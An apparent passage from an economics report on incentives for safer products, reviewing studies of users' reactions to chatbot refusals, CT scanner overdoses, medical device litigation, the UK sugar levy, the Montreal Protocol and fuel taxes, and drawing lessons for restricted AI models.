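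A weaker survey, by the AI vendor Pearl, asked about accuracy. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reports that 61 percent of millennials and 42 percent of Generation Z said they would pay for AI if its answers were better. The question behind those figures did not include a price, and accuracy is again a benefit to the buyer.

Direct evidence on third-party safety is scarce, and two further experiments may not add much because neither registration lists protection for strangers among the features. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, planned to ask about 5,000 American adults to choose between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and price. Benedetti and Blasco (2026), in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, vary the price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, subject area and image features of chatbots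 for students.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The same people could still be unwilling to pay much for safety as buyers, because a law binds every developer, while a single customer who pays for a safer model bears the cost and barely changes the risk. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would earn by selling the safer product voluntarily.

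### How users react to refusals

There is much more evidence about refusals, the part of a restricted model that customers notice. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, and only 4 percent when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, won 16 percent. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly about something like illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

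Users' reactions to a refusal depend heavily on how the model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' actual motives had almost no effect on their reactions. The restricted cybersecurity model does much the same when it explains a flaw without writing the attack, so part of its alignment tax may come from blunt refusals, which a developer can correct cheaply.

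Explaining a refusal helps less. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants still preferred invented answers to refusals. Even when a safety feature protects the buyer, then, an assistant that admits it doesn't know may please its user less than one that misleads them.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the logs of 15 models to test whether users leave after a refusal, which votes and ratings do not show. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev compared such cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt, and checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, users were significantly less likely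 to do so after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

A simple comparison would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to 3 points after adjustment, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect also depends on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts.

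This loss is small for most customers. If one conversation in 50 begins with a refusal, and a refusal lowers the share of users who continue by 7.6 points, the overall share falls by about 0.15 points. Among network testers who meet a refusal in every third conversation, it falls by about 2.5 points. The logs come from older models and from websites popular with enthusiasts, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. Ending a conversation is also a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription.

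### Customers who want the hazardous function

Kireyev found that in one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the written messages following a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Users who do this see the safety restriction as a defect. No realistic premium or label would make a criminal accept the restricted model as a substitute, and a professional tester may want the same function for legitimate reasons.

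Such customers can switch to a competitor's model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same kind of paired comparison to estimate how moderation affects market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Requiring the same moderation from every model could therefore increase market concentration in favour of the proprietary ones. Without such a requirement, a developer that restricts its model loses some sales and part of the harm moves to a competitor, so the true *H* − *h* is smaller than a comparison of the developer's own two products suggests.

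Experiments with small sums are also a poor guide to how buyers respond to catastrophic risk. In the earlier liability example, the restricted model reduced expected harm by $9 billion. Spread over a million customers, that is $9,000 each, so even a buyer with a γ of 0.01 should be willing to pay $90 more. Nobody has tested whether buyers reason this way when the disaster is remote and their own purchase contributes almost nothing to it. Buyers would also have to believe the seller's safety claims. Laboratory researchers guarantee which product is harmful, but a customer comparing two AI models usually has to rely on what the developers say.

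A convincing test would offer real subscriptions to two assistants that work equally well for the buyer but pose different risks to strangers. It could use the bidding method from *PRISM-X*, or the one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where participants chose whether to keep or change their chatbot and a random 1 percent had one of their choices carried out. To separate γ from *B*, the test would have to vary protection for strangers and protection for the user independently. It would also have to vary who vouches for the safety claim and include an unrestricted open-weight model among the options.

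The participants would have to include companies, since all these AI studies looked at individual users. Employers and schools pay for many subscriptions, including 72 percent of the paid Copilot plans in Zou's survey. A company that uses an AI agent to serve its customers may pay for safety that an individual would not, because it could lose those customers or be sued. Purchase records can show how organisations spend real money, as they do for hospitals that bought scanners after the CT overdoses, but in that case the people at risk were the hospitals' own patients.

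## Statistical studies of innovation after accidents and lawsuits

In October 2009 the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. About a year earlier the hospital had changed a scanner's settings to show blood flow more clearly, which also raised the dose. In the two years after the disclosure, the New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

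The FDA concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken none of its rules, because their scanners would not have overdosed anyone if hospitals had followed the instructions. There was no recall and no change in liability law, but the share of patients who thought a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer rose from 3 percent in a 2002 survey to 25 percent in a 2010 survey. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used the episode to test whether buyers' fear can lead companies to develop safer products.

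### Patents and products after the CT overdoses

The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, 140 of which cover radiation diagnosis. Galasso and Luo chose the eight concerned with safety, such as shielding and exposure control, as their treated group and used the other 132, which cover everything else about the same kinds of machine, as controls. They then used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. A general boom in scanner research would raise patenting in both groups and so cancel out.

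From 2010 to 2015, inventors filed about 3.4 successful patent applications a year in the average safety subclass. If the earlier gap between the safety subclasses and the controls had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 1.6, so the increase was about 110 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the overdoses. The gap then widened and became statistically significant in 2013.

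The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. If a company moves engineers from image quality to radiation safety, safety patents rise and control patents fall, so the comparison counts the same move twice. This is a real possibility, since companies active in both groups filed 87 percent of the safety patents. With other medical devices as controls, such as ultrasound machines, pacemakers and replacement joints, the increase was between 56 and 87 percent. It was 36 percent when companies that patented in both groups were also excluded, which removed more than half of the safety patents. These later comparisons are better for estimating how much safety research was added, but the first is the right one for testing whether research changed direction.

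Applications to sell new diagnostic devices that emit radiation also rose, by about 30 percent relative to applications for other devices, although this result was only marginally significant. Almost all of the increase came from applications whose safety summaries contained the word "dose".

### The return of a shelved imaging method

Some of the new safety features were cheap. Manufacturers added dose displays, alarms for unusually high settings and software that records each patient's exposure. The head of Cedars-Sinai had asked for several of these in a document sent to the FDA soon after the disclosure.

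The other major change, *iterative reconstruction*, was harder. A scanner computes a picture from its X-ray measurements, and for 30 years nearly every manufacturer had used a fast method called filtered back projection, which produces worse pictures at lower doses. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the picture and improves it over many rounds of calculation, and it can cut the dose by up to 90 percent. It dates from the 1970s, but manufacturers had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method.

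Faster computers had reduced that problem by 2010, but the method was still slower, and its pictures had a smooth, artificial look that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to, by one estimate. It was therefore a safer but less useful substitute, much like a restricted AI model. GE and Siemens offered it in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi in 2015. Of the 66 later applications for CT products that included the method, 38 advertised a lower dose, compared with none of the 118 for products without it.

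An industry insider told the researchers that before the overdoses, doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff" and dose had been a secondary concern. The first products came so quickly that the manufacturers must have had much of the technology ready. Because the scandal gave them a reason to sell and improve something they already knew how to make, this case is weaker evidence that fear can lead to the invention of new technology.

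Innovation in substitutes that avoid X-rays rose much less. Patents and new product applications for ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) increased by about 10 percent, and only the increase in patents was statistically significant. Galasso and Luo infer that making radiation machines safer was more profitable than developing alternatives to them. The climate model of Acemoglu and colleagues suggests a similar outcome for AI, with many restricted versions of existing models and few new kinds of system.

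*Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, the version of the study published in *Management Science*, reports that companies of all sizes responded similarly in their patenting, but large established ones did more of the harder work, introducing more new products and doing more with iterative reconstruction.

### What hospitals bought and used

If fear of radiation was the cause, hospitals should have used their old scanners less and replaced them sooner. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20 percent relative to low-radiation X-rays, and by a similar amount relative to MRI and ultrasound. Hospitals and clinics also became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, relative to a chest X-ray machine.

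Most other explanations fit only one of these changes. Cheaper scanners might explain only the upgrades, but a benchmark price for scanners was rising. Lower Medicare payments might explain only the drop in scans, but payments for high-radiation procedures did not fall relative to those for other procedures. Both changes were also larger in California and Alabama, the states with the six hospitals the FDA investigated.

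Hospitals had reason to pay for a lower dose because they wanted to keep worried patients, satisfy their own doctors and avoid being sued. The study doesn't separate these motives, so it cannot show what would have happened in the market without the threat of liability.

### How neutral the regime was

From the last quarter of 2009, the FDA became substantially slower at clearing radiation devices relative to other devices. The delay applied equally to all new machines, whatever their dose. Scanners already in hospitals did not need another review, so the delay probably put safer new machines at a disadvantage, yet companies developed them anyway. However, the average delay could hide quicker clearance for machines with better dose control. If manufacturers expected that, the slower review partly rewarded safety.

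The FDA also wrote to the manufacturers' trade association to recommend alarms, clearer settings and better training, and the association issued standards along those lines in 2010 and 2013. The alarms and displays are therefore poor evidence of what buyers achieve under neutral regulation. Iterative reconstruction is better evidence, because it was not among the features recommended in the FDA's letter or the industry standards.

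Some doubt about manufacturers' motives remains even in that case. Congress held a hearing in February 2010, and 134 members co-sponsored a bill to require certification for the people who operate the machines. The bill never passed, but manufacturers may have cut doses partly to avoid stricter rules. Patent counts cannot separate that motive from concern about customers.

### New products during mass lawsuits

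In the scanner case, the manufacturers faced worried customers but no wave of lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines the effects of mass lawsuits, in which federal courts bring many similar claims before one judge. The study covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants, facing more than 215,000 individual claims, but the lawsuits involved only 28 of 2,089 product categories. The 2024 version is a working paper; the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published the final version in 2026.

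In years without a lawsuit, a defendant company had a 37 percent chance of applying to sell at least one new product in the category it was sued over. During a lawsuit, the chance was about 15 percentage points lower, a fall of about 40 percent. Half of the completed lawsuits took about seven years or more. Competitors' chance of applying in the same category fell by about 6 points. The defendants' applications in other categories did not fall, and in more distant categories of the same medical specialty they rose by about 5 points.

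Applications recovered by about the second year after a lawsuit ended. The companies didn't cut their patenting in the meantime, and may have increased it, though matching patent classes to product categories is imprecise. They seem to have continued inventing while keeping the results off the market.

The fall lasted as long as the lawsuit did, whether the lawsuit was short or long, so the time needed for redesign cannot fully explain it. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies feared claimants would use a safer design as evidence against them, and industry insiders told the researchers the same. Liability law thus delayed the improvements it is meant to encourage. Competitors, which had no redesign to hide, could still wait to learn what the courts and the FDA would consider safe.

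A simple model in the paper's appendix shows why a lawsuit can speed up or slow down replacement. Suppose a device has 100,000 users. The lawsuit reduces what each would pay for the old version by $200, and continuing to sell that version adds an average of $300 per user in legal costs. Replacing it is then worth an extra $50 million to the company. The lawsuit therefore speeds up replacement if making the new version safe costs an extra $40 million, but slows it down if the extra cost is $60 million.

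### Hidden injury reports and the Riegel ruling

A company may launch fewer new products during lawsuits even if the lawsuits did not cause the fall, because a troubled product line could both attract claims and reduce launches. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for events that made lawsuits more or less likely without otherwise affecting new products, which economists call *instruments*. They found two in the regulation of medical devices.

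The FDA normally puts reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database, where lawyers search for promising cases. Between 1999 and 2019, as an administrative shortcut, it let manufacturers in about 100 product categories file summary reports instead and did not release them. The hidden reports reached 5.8 million before journalists revealed the programme. Two devices with equally bad records could therefore look very different to a lawyer. Public reports made a lawsuit more likely, while hidden reports did not.

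Companies had some choice about what to put in the hidden database, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second version that ignored this choice and used only the number and type of incidents and whether the company was likely to have known about the programme. They also left out the first 12 categories to join, which the FDA had picked because their problems were already familiar.

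The other event was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2008. The FDA puts the riskiest devices through a full scientific review and most others through a lighter process based mainly on whether they are equivalent to existing devices. The court ruled that state liability claims cannot challenge the features of a device that passed the full review, but this protection did not extend to devices cleared by the lighter process. After the ruling, lawsuits over fully reviewed devices became less common relative to other high-risk devices, by about 3 percentage points.

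In both tests, lawsuits reduced new product applications. The tests are of little use for measuring the size of the effect, because their estimates imply that a lawsuit lowers a company's chance of applying by between 109 and 353 percentage points, and no probability can fall by more than 100. Galasso and Luo interpret the larger figures as a sign that the 40 percent estimate may be too low. A safer interpretation is that the tests support the direction of the effect but leave its size open.

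### Whether the later devices were safer

Devices launched during and after the lawsuits had better safety records. For devices launched during a lawsuit, the share of incident reports describing an injury or death, rather than only a malfunction, was 21 percentage points lower than for devices the company had launched in the same category before the lawsuit. For devices launched afterwards, it was 47 points lower than before the lawsuit. The total number of reports also fell.

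Nobody has data on how often doctors used each device, so these figures could mislead. A device that sells badly produces few reports of any kind. Doctors might also have avoided using the newer devices on their sickest patients, which would make the devices look safer than they are.

The second test was a search of the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", which appeared in about 6.6 percent of them. In the affected fields, this share rose by 1.7 percentage points during a lawsuit and returned to normal afterwards. The measure does not depend on how many devices were in use, but it is crude, because an inventor can describe almost any improvement as the solution to a problem. The tests have different weaknesses and their results agree, so the lawsuits probably did shift companies towards safer designs.

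### When the supplier pays

Liability had a much worse effect on the makers of medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek led the American market for artificial jaw joints, each of which contained about five cents' worth of plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, after it had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from the jaw joints.

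DuPont then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other suppliers followed. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effects by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw joints and breast implants, which had their own safety scandals, so the study covers products such as heart valves and artificial hips that merely needed similar materials.

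Patenting of these implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices, across companies of every size and patents of every quality. Innovation in the plastics did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of that business. Galasso and Luo's published version (2022) also describes the effect on implants as large.

Two facts suggest that the loss of materials caused much of the decline in implant innovation, rather than lower demand from patients or implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. The number of implant operations did not drop relative to other procedures, and American inventors cut back far more than foreign ones, who sold in the same market but could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States.

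In 1998 Congress exempted implant makers' suppliers from liability if they provided only raw materials or components that were not defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years, though by then implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered stronger guarantees. Patenting never rose above its earlier trend, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo roughly estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but this does not fully count the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

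### Two studies of liability in general

These cases concern sudden shocks, whereas Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, looked at ordinary differences between large American companies in the 1980s. According to Galasso and Luo, the study found that companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their money on research. This fits the idea that companies respond to liability by making their products safer. But the study compared different companies at one time, and companies with novel products may need both more research and more insurance.

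*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) compared states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits with states that left their laws unchanged. Patenting of medical devices fell significantly in the first group relative to the second. The reforms had reduced the liability of doctors, who are the device industry's customers. A doctor who is less likely to be sued has less reason to pay for a device that prevents mistakes. The reverse should also hold, so making a product's users liable can create demand for a safer version without any new duty on its manufacturer.

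Neither study shows that more liability always means more research. An average across large companies reveals little about a company in DuPont's position, where the cost was thousands of times the revenue.

### Why the results differ

A company's response depended partly on whether it could reduce the danger. Scanner makers could lower the dose, and device makers could redesign their products. DuPont made an ordinary plastic that many industries used. It had no special knowledge of jaw surgery and could not make the joint safer, but it could stop supplying the plastic.

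| Case | Who was under pressure | Cost to that company | Available response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT overdoses | Hospitals, and through them scanner makers | Limited | A known imaging method | More safety patents and new products |
| Mass lawsuits | Device makers | High, but mostly confined to one category | Redesign after the lawsuit | Delay, then probably safer devices |
| Implant materials | Suppliers of plastics | Far more than the sales were worth | Withdrawal | Fewer new implants |

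The switching condition for AI developers in the section on economic models compares the profits and liabilities of two products. DuPont's case shows that the company must also want to stay in the market. If expected liability exceeds profit for both the safer product and the hazardous one, the company sells neither, however large the difference between them. A supplier could in theory raise its price to cover the risk, but plastics suppliers sold the same material to many industries, often through wholesalers, so they could not easily charge implant makers more or judge which implants were dangerous.

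In the model behind the scanner study, fear of a product reduces research on its risky versions and increases research on safer ones. Total research rises if the product could be made much safer, and can fall if existing versions are already about as safe as science allows. Scanners could be made much safer, since engineers knew of a method that could cut the dose by up to 90 percent.

Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, add that a safety feature can earn money by attracting customers and by protecting the manufacturer in court. Iterative reconstruction did both. Surgical robots attract hospitals, but they also attract lawsuits because they are new and complicated. The maker of the leading system faced 253 federal cases between 2009 and 2022. Childproof medicine containers protect the drug company from claims, but many adults, especially older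 ones, find them too hard to open.

### How far this carries over to AI

A restricted cybersecurity model is more like a childproof container than a lower-dose scanner, because it inconveniences its buyers and mostly protects other people. Hospitals, by contrast, had selfish reasons to pay for lower-dose scanners, since their own patients could go elsewhere or sue.

Suppose the product in the example of the 100,000 device users were an AI model and all of its victims were outsiders. Users would not fear for themselves, so the $200 drop in what each would pay would disappear, and replacing the old version would be worth $30 million instead of $50 million. If victims could trace only a tenth of the harm to the product, replacing it would be worth $3 million. A $40 million redesign, which made sense for the medical device, would then lose $37 million.

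The scanner results apply better to AI products that can hurt the buyer or the buyer's customers. A bank whose AI agent might leak clients' records is in much the same position as a hospital with an old scanner. Scanner makers that had no part in the overdoses still responded to them, so a well-publicised accident at one bank could lead other banks to demand safer agents from every developer. These banks would still need a way to compare agents' safety, and the chance that an agent will misbehave is much harder to measure than radiation dose, which a hospital can read off the machine and a manufacturer can print in a brochure.

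The hidden injury reports may be the most useful evidence on harm to outsiders. They suggest that information about accidents leads to lawsuits only if the public can see it. Under the EU's code of practice, AI companies report serious incidents to the authorities. If the authorities keep those reports confidential, the reports will do little to help victims or their lawyers, and the developer of the more dangerous model will face less pressure from the courts than its safety record warrants.

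The seven-year delay may not apply to AI developers. A device company can keep selling an old hip implant during years of litigation, but an AI developer that held back every new model for that long would lose its customers. It might instead release new models on schedule and leave out, or avoid documenting, any safeguard that would make the old model look defective. Counting new products would not reveal this delay in safeguards.

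AI also has suppliers in DuPont's position, and Galasso and Luo name it as a field where the implant problem could recur. An upstream provider may earn a small fee from a start-up that uses its model for medical advice or network security. If the start-up goes bankrupt after an accident, the victims will seek compensation from the provider. A provider that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones might refuse to serve anyone in the sector, and the start-ups building safer products would lose access to the model too.

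The comparison is weaker on who can prevent the harm. Nothing was wrong with DuPont's plastic in its ordinary uses, and the company could not have foreseen how a jaw joint would fail. An AI model's ability to write working attacks, by contrast, is part of the model itself, and its developer can test for it and restrict it. The argument for exempting plastics suppliers therefore does not extend easily to AI developers. Withdrawal would not always be a loss. If liability led a developer to stop offering unrestricted attack-writing to anonymous users, a safer product would have replaced a riskier one. Withdrawal would do harm if the developer also removed the restricted version because courts treated the two alike.

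## Statistical studies of innovation under product and environmental rules

Manufacturers face unplanned pressure from accidents and lawsuits, and deliberate pressure from governments. Governments have tried very different rules on products that come in a safer and a more hazardous form. Some rules charge each product according to its hazard, others restrict only the more hazardous form, and others put every new product through the same review. Where governments have relied on voluntary targets instead, the results give some idea of what manufacturers do without a charge.

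### A levy that rises with sugar content

In March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks, which it began to collect in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and the products of very small companies are exempt. The levy is close to an outcome-based rule, because it applies the same test to every drink it covers and uses sugar as a rough measure of harm to health.

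Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, used 209,637 observations of drinks on the websites of three large supermarkets between September 2015 and February 2019. The share of drinks within the levy's scope that were above the 5-gram threshold fell from 51.7 percent before the announcement to 15.4 percent by February 2019, 33.8 percentage points lower than if the earlier trend had continued. Most of the fall came shortly before the levy took effect, so manufacturers used the two years' notice to change their recipes. They also changed more recipes than the government expected. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million forecast.

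The study's main weakness is its control group. The levy covered the whole country, so Scarborough and colleagues could only check their result against exempt drinks, and the share of those above 5 grams also fell, by 7.9 points relative to its trend. Subtracting that fall would leave an effect of about 26 points. This estimate might be too low, since makers of exempt drinks may have cut sugar for fear of losing the exemption. The study also gave rarely bought drinks the same weight as best-sellers.

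Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe on mean sales-weighted*, addressed both problems by using sales figures and comparing Britain with a weighted mix of eight European countries that had no soft drink tax. By 2022 the average British soft drink contained 1.7 grams less sugar per 100 millilitres than the comparison predicted, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.6 grams.

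The same method showed no statistically significant effect in the three other countries with taxes that rise with sugar content. France and Portugal had small reductions, and in Ireland the average barely changed, although the Irish tax has two steps like the British one. All three countries charge less than Britain, so the size of the charge may matter, but four countries are too few to tell. A second method, however, showed significant reductions in France and Portugal.

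### Where the levy stops working

Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy on the soft*, followed drinks at the supermarket chain Tesco until March 2020. Of 87 drinks initially in the top band, 39 dropped below 5 grams and 13 moved to the middle band. Only 3 of 175 exempt drinks with similar amounts of sugar dropped below 8 grams. The data start 20 months after the announcement, so they miss earlier changes by companies.

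One of the drinks, Irn-Bru, went from 10.3 grams of sugar per 100 ml to 4.7. The manufacturer would have owed 48 pence in levy on a two-litre bottle of the old recipe, and it owes nothing on the new one. Stopping at 8.5 grams would have saved nothing, stopping at 7.9 would have saved 12 pence, and going from 4.7 to 2 would save nothing more.

Manufacturers responded to these steps. Scarborough and colleagues found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar after the levy began. According to government figures, average sugar content fell by 46 percent between 2015 and 2020 and by 47 percent between 2015 and 2024, so it barely fell further once most drinks were under the threshold. The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028. Manufacturers objected that it was unfairly changing the target and that cutting more sugar from many drinks would drive customers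 away.

An AI rule with a threshold would probably also lead developers to make their models just safe enough to pass. It would need a better measure of hazard than computing power. The sugar levy is based on the hazard itself, which a laboratory can measure cheaply. But the levy covers only that hazard and does not account for any risk from artificial sweeteners. The share of eligible drinks at Tesco containing them rose from 73 to 80 percent.

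The share of supermarkets' own-brand drinks above the sugar threshold was already falling before the UK announced its tax on sugary drinks. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages, United Kingdom* reports that only Tesco and ASDA had publicly announced plans for gradual sugar cuts by then. People who buy own-brand drinks tend to care more about price than quality, so a supermarket probably risks less than a famous brand by changing a recipe. Coca-Cola cut the average sugar content of its British soft drinks by 22 percent between 2015 and 2020, while three other large manufacturers cut theirs by 56 to 66 percent. All four had the same incentive, but Coca-Cola probably risked losing more customers.

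### Voluntary targets for food and drink

In 2016 Britain asked companies to reduce sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake, but it did not tax sugar in food. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) reports that companies reduced sugar by 3.5 percent. The total amount of sugar sold in these foods rose by 7.1 percent, partly because people ate more at home during the pandemic.

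| Product | Pressure on manufacturers | Period | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| British soft drinks | Levy | 2015–2020 | −46% |
| British packaged milk drinks | Voluntary target of 20% | 2017–2020 | −29.7% (added sugar only) |
| British breakfast cereals | Voluntary target of 20% | 2015–2020 | −14.9% |
| British chocolate | Voluntary target of 20% | 2015–2020 | −0.9% |
| All British foods in the programme | Voluntary target of 20% | 2015–2020 | −3.5% |
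| German soft drinks | Industry pledge of 15% by 2025 | 2015–2021 | −2% |

The gap between 46 and 3.5 percent exaggerates the effect of the levy because the products differ. A drinks company can replace sugar with water and a little sweetener. In chocolate, sugar provides bulk as well as taste, so a bar with half the sugar would need another ingredient to replace the lost bulk. Product differences also mattered within the voluntary programme, where cereal makers cut sugar much more than chocolate makers did, even though both had the same target and neither was taxed.

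Milk drinks did even better than their target. As with soft drinks, manufacturers add much of the sugar and can leave it out. But these manufacturers also had reason to worry about a tax, because the government had suggested it might extend the levy to milk drinks, which it will do in 2028. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what companies do when they expect no rule.

Germany offers a better comparison because the product is the same. von Philipsborn, Huizinga and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Evaluation of Germany’s Sugar Reduction Strategy for Soft Drinks*, used one commercial database for both countries. German and British soft drinks contained the same average amount of sugar in 2015, 5.3 grams per 100 millilitres. By 2021 the German average was 5.2 grams, a fall of 2 percent, and the British average was 3.8, a fall of 29 percent. (The British government's own figures start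 from a lower level, which is one reason to compare percentages only within a single source.)

That study describes trends without trying to establish their causes, and the researchers chose Britain as a model of good practice. Replacing Britain with Ireland removes the contrast, since Irish soft drinks were taxed and changed even less than German ones. The sugar studies therefore support only the conclusion that a large enough charge on the hazard can get a whole industry to change its recipes within a few years if the safer recipe is easy to make, while a voluntary pledge for the same product may achieve almost nothing.

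Most of the harm from sugar falls on the person who drinks it, although a public health service shares the cost. German drinkers therefore had a selfish reason to want less sugar, yet the market hardly changed. A restricted cybersecurity model mostly protects people other than its buyers, so its developer should expect buyers to help even less.

### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Because the treaty restricts the hazardous product directly, the response to it is evidence of what a restriction can achieve, and the years before it give some idea of what the market did without one.

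Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tests whether the Montreal Protocol led to new research by comparing molecules that can replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone depletion. In an earlier draft, she estimated that patents on the substitutes increased by 400 percent and scientific articles by 500 percent after the signing, relative to the control group. The published estimates may differ, but she also concludes in the published version that the treaty increased research on substitutes.

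An increase of 400 percent means five times as many patents. If inventors filed 10 patents a year on each group before the treaty and continued to file 10 on the control group, they would file 50 a year on the substitutes after it, 40 of them because of the treaty.

Dugoua disputes the popular explanation that the treaty succeeded because industry already had substitutes ready and so lost little by agreeing. Her results imply that much of the work on substitutes came after governments had committed themselves. But patents are a poor measure of how much invention remained to be done. An early patent might describe the molecule that everyone later used, and 40 later ones might cover cheaper ways to make it. That later work can still decide whether a substitute reaches the market, as it did for low-dose CT scanning.

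The comparison also depends on which molecules count as substitutes. If researchers identify them by looking at what eventually replaced CFCs, the list will over-represent molecules that attracted a lot of work. Chemists may also have switched from working on the control molecules to working on the substitutes, which would inflate the estimate, as in the scanner study.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* describes the original treaty as unambitious but binding, and argues that such an agreement can lower the later cost of protecting the environment by encouraging invention. Game theory predicts that countries will sign these agreements only when compliance is already cheap, but Dugoua argues that signing can itself make compliance cheap. For AI, this suggests that a modest but certain restriction might do more to encourage substitutes than a severe one that developers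 expect governments to abandon, although the study does not compare the two.

### Fuel prices and a carmaker's own past

The Montreal Protocol gave chemical companies little choice about abandoning CFCs, whereas fuel taxes let carmakers continue with petrol engines but make petrol cars more expensive to drive. Fuel taxes are a good example of an outcome-based rule, because halving a car's fuel use halves the tax, whatever technology the car uses. Drivers pay the tax, so carmakers have a reason to reduce fuel use to attract buyers.

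Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, examined car industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. Carmakers face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. Those that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices filed relatively more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

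The study also found that firms that had mostly worked on dirty technology tended to continue with it, as did firms exposed to a lot of dirty research by others. Two carmakers can therefore respond differently to the same fuel price. A company with hundreds of engineers who know how to improve petrol engines will probably find another engine improvement cheaper to develop than its first good battery.

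This is the best direct evidence for the loop in the climate model described earlier, where research goes to the technology that is already ahead. Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology. Their finding that a large enough rise would do this fits the theory that strong pressure can eventually make the loop favor clean technology, but the simulation assumes that companies continue to behave as they had in the data.

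Fuel prices move with the oil market as well as with tax, so the study mostly shows how inventors respond to price. A carmaker may respond more to a tax than to an oil shock if it expects the tax to last, or less if it expects the next government to repeal it. Countries with expensive fuel may also support clean research in other ways, and the effect of that support is hard to separate from the effect of price. The study also counts hybrid patents as clean, although hybrids still burn petrol.

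Governments can tax carbon through fuel because every litre of petrol releases about the same amount of it. No unit of AI use causes a similarly consistent amount of harm. A thousand requests for help with ordinary programming may do no harm, while one working attack on a hospital may do a great deal. A tax on each request or on computing power would therefore be a uniform rule rather than an outcome-based one.

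The finding about past research is easier to apply, and it gives another reason to expect established AI companies to restrict their existing models. A safer system built on different principles is more likely to come from a company that started with those principles, often a new and small one.

### How long the first product waits

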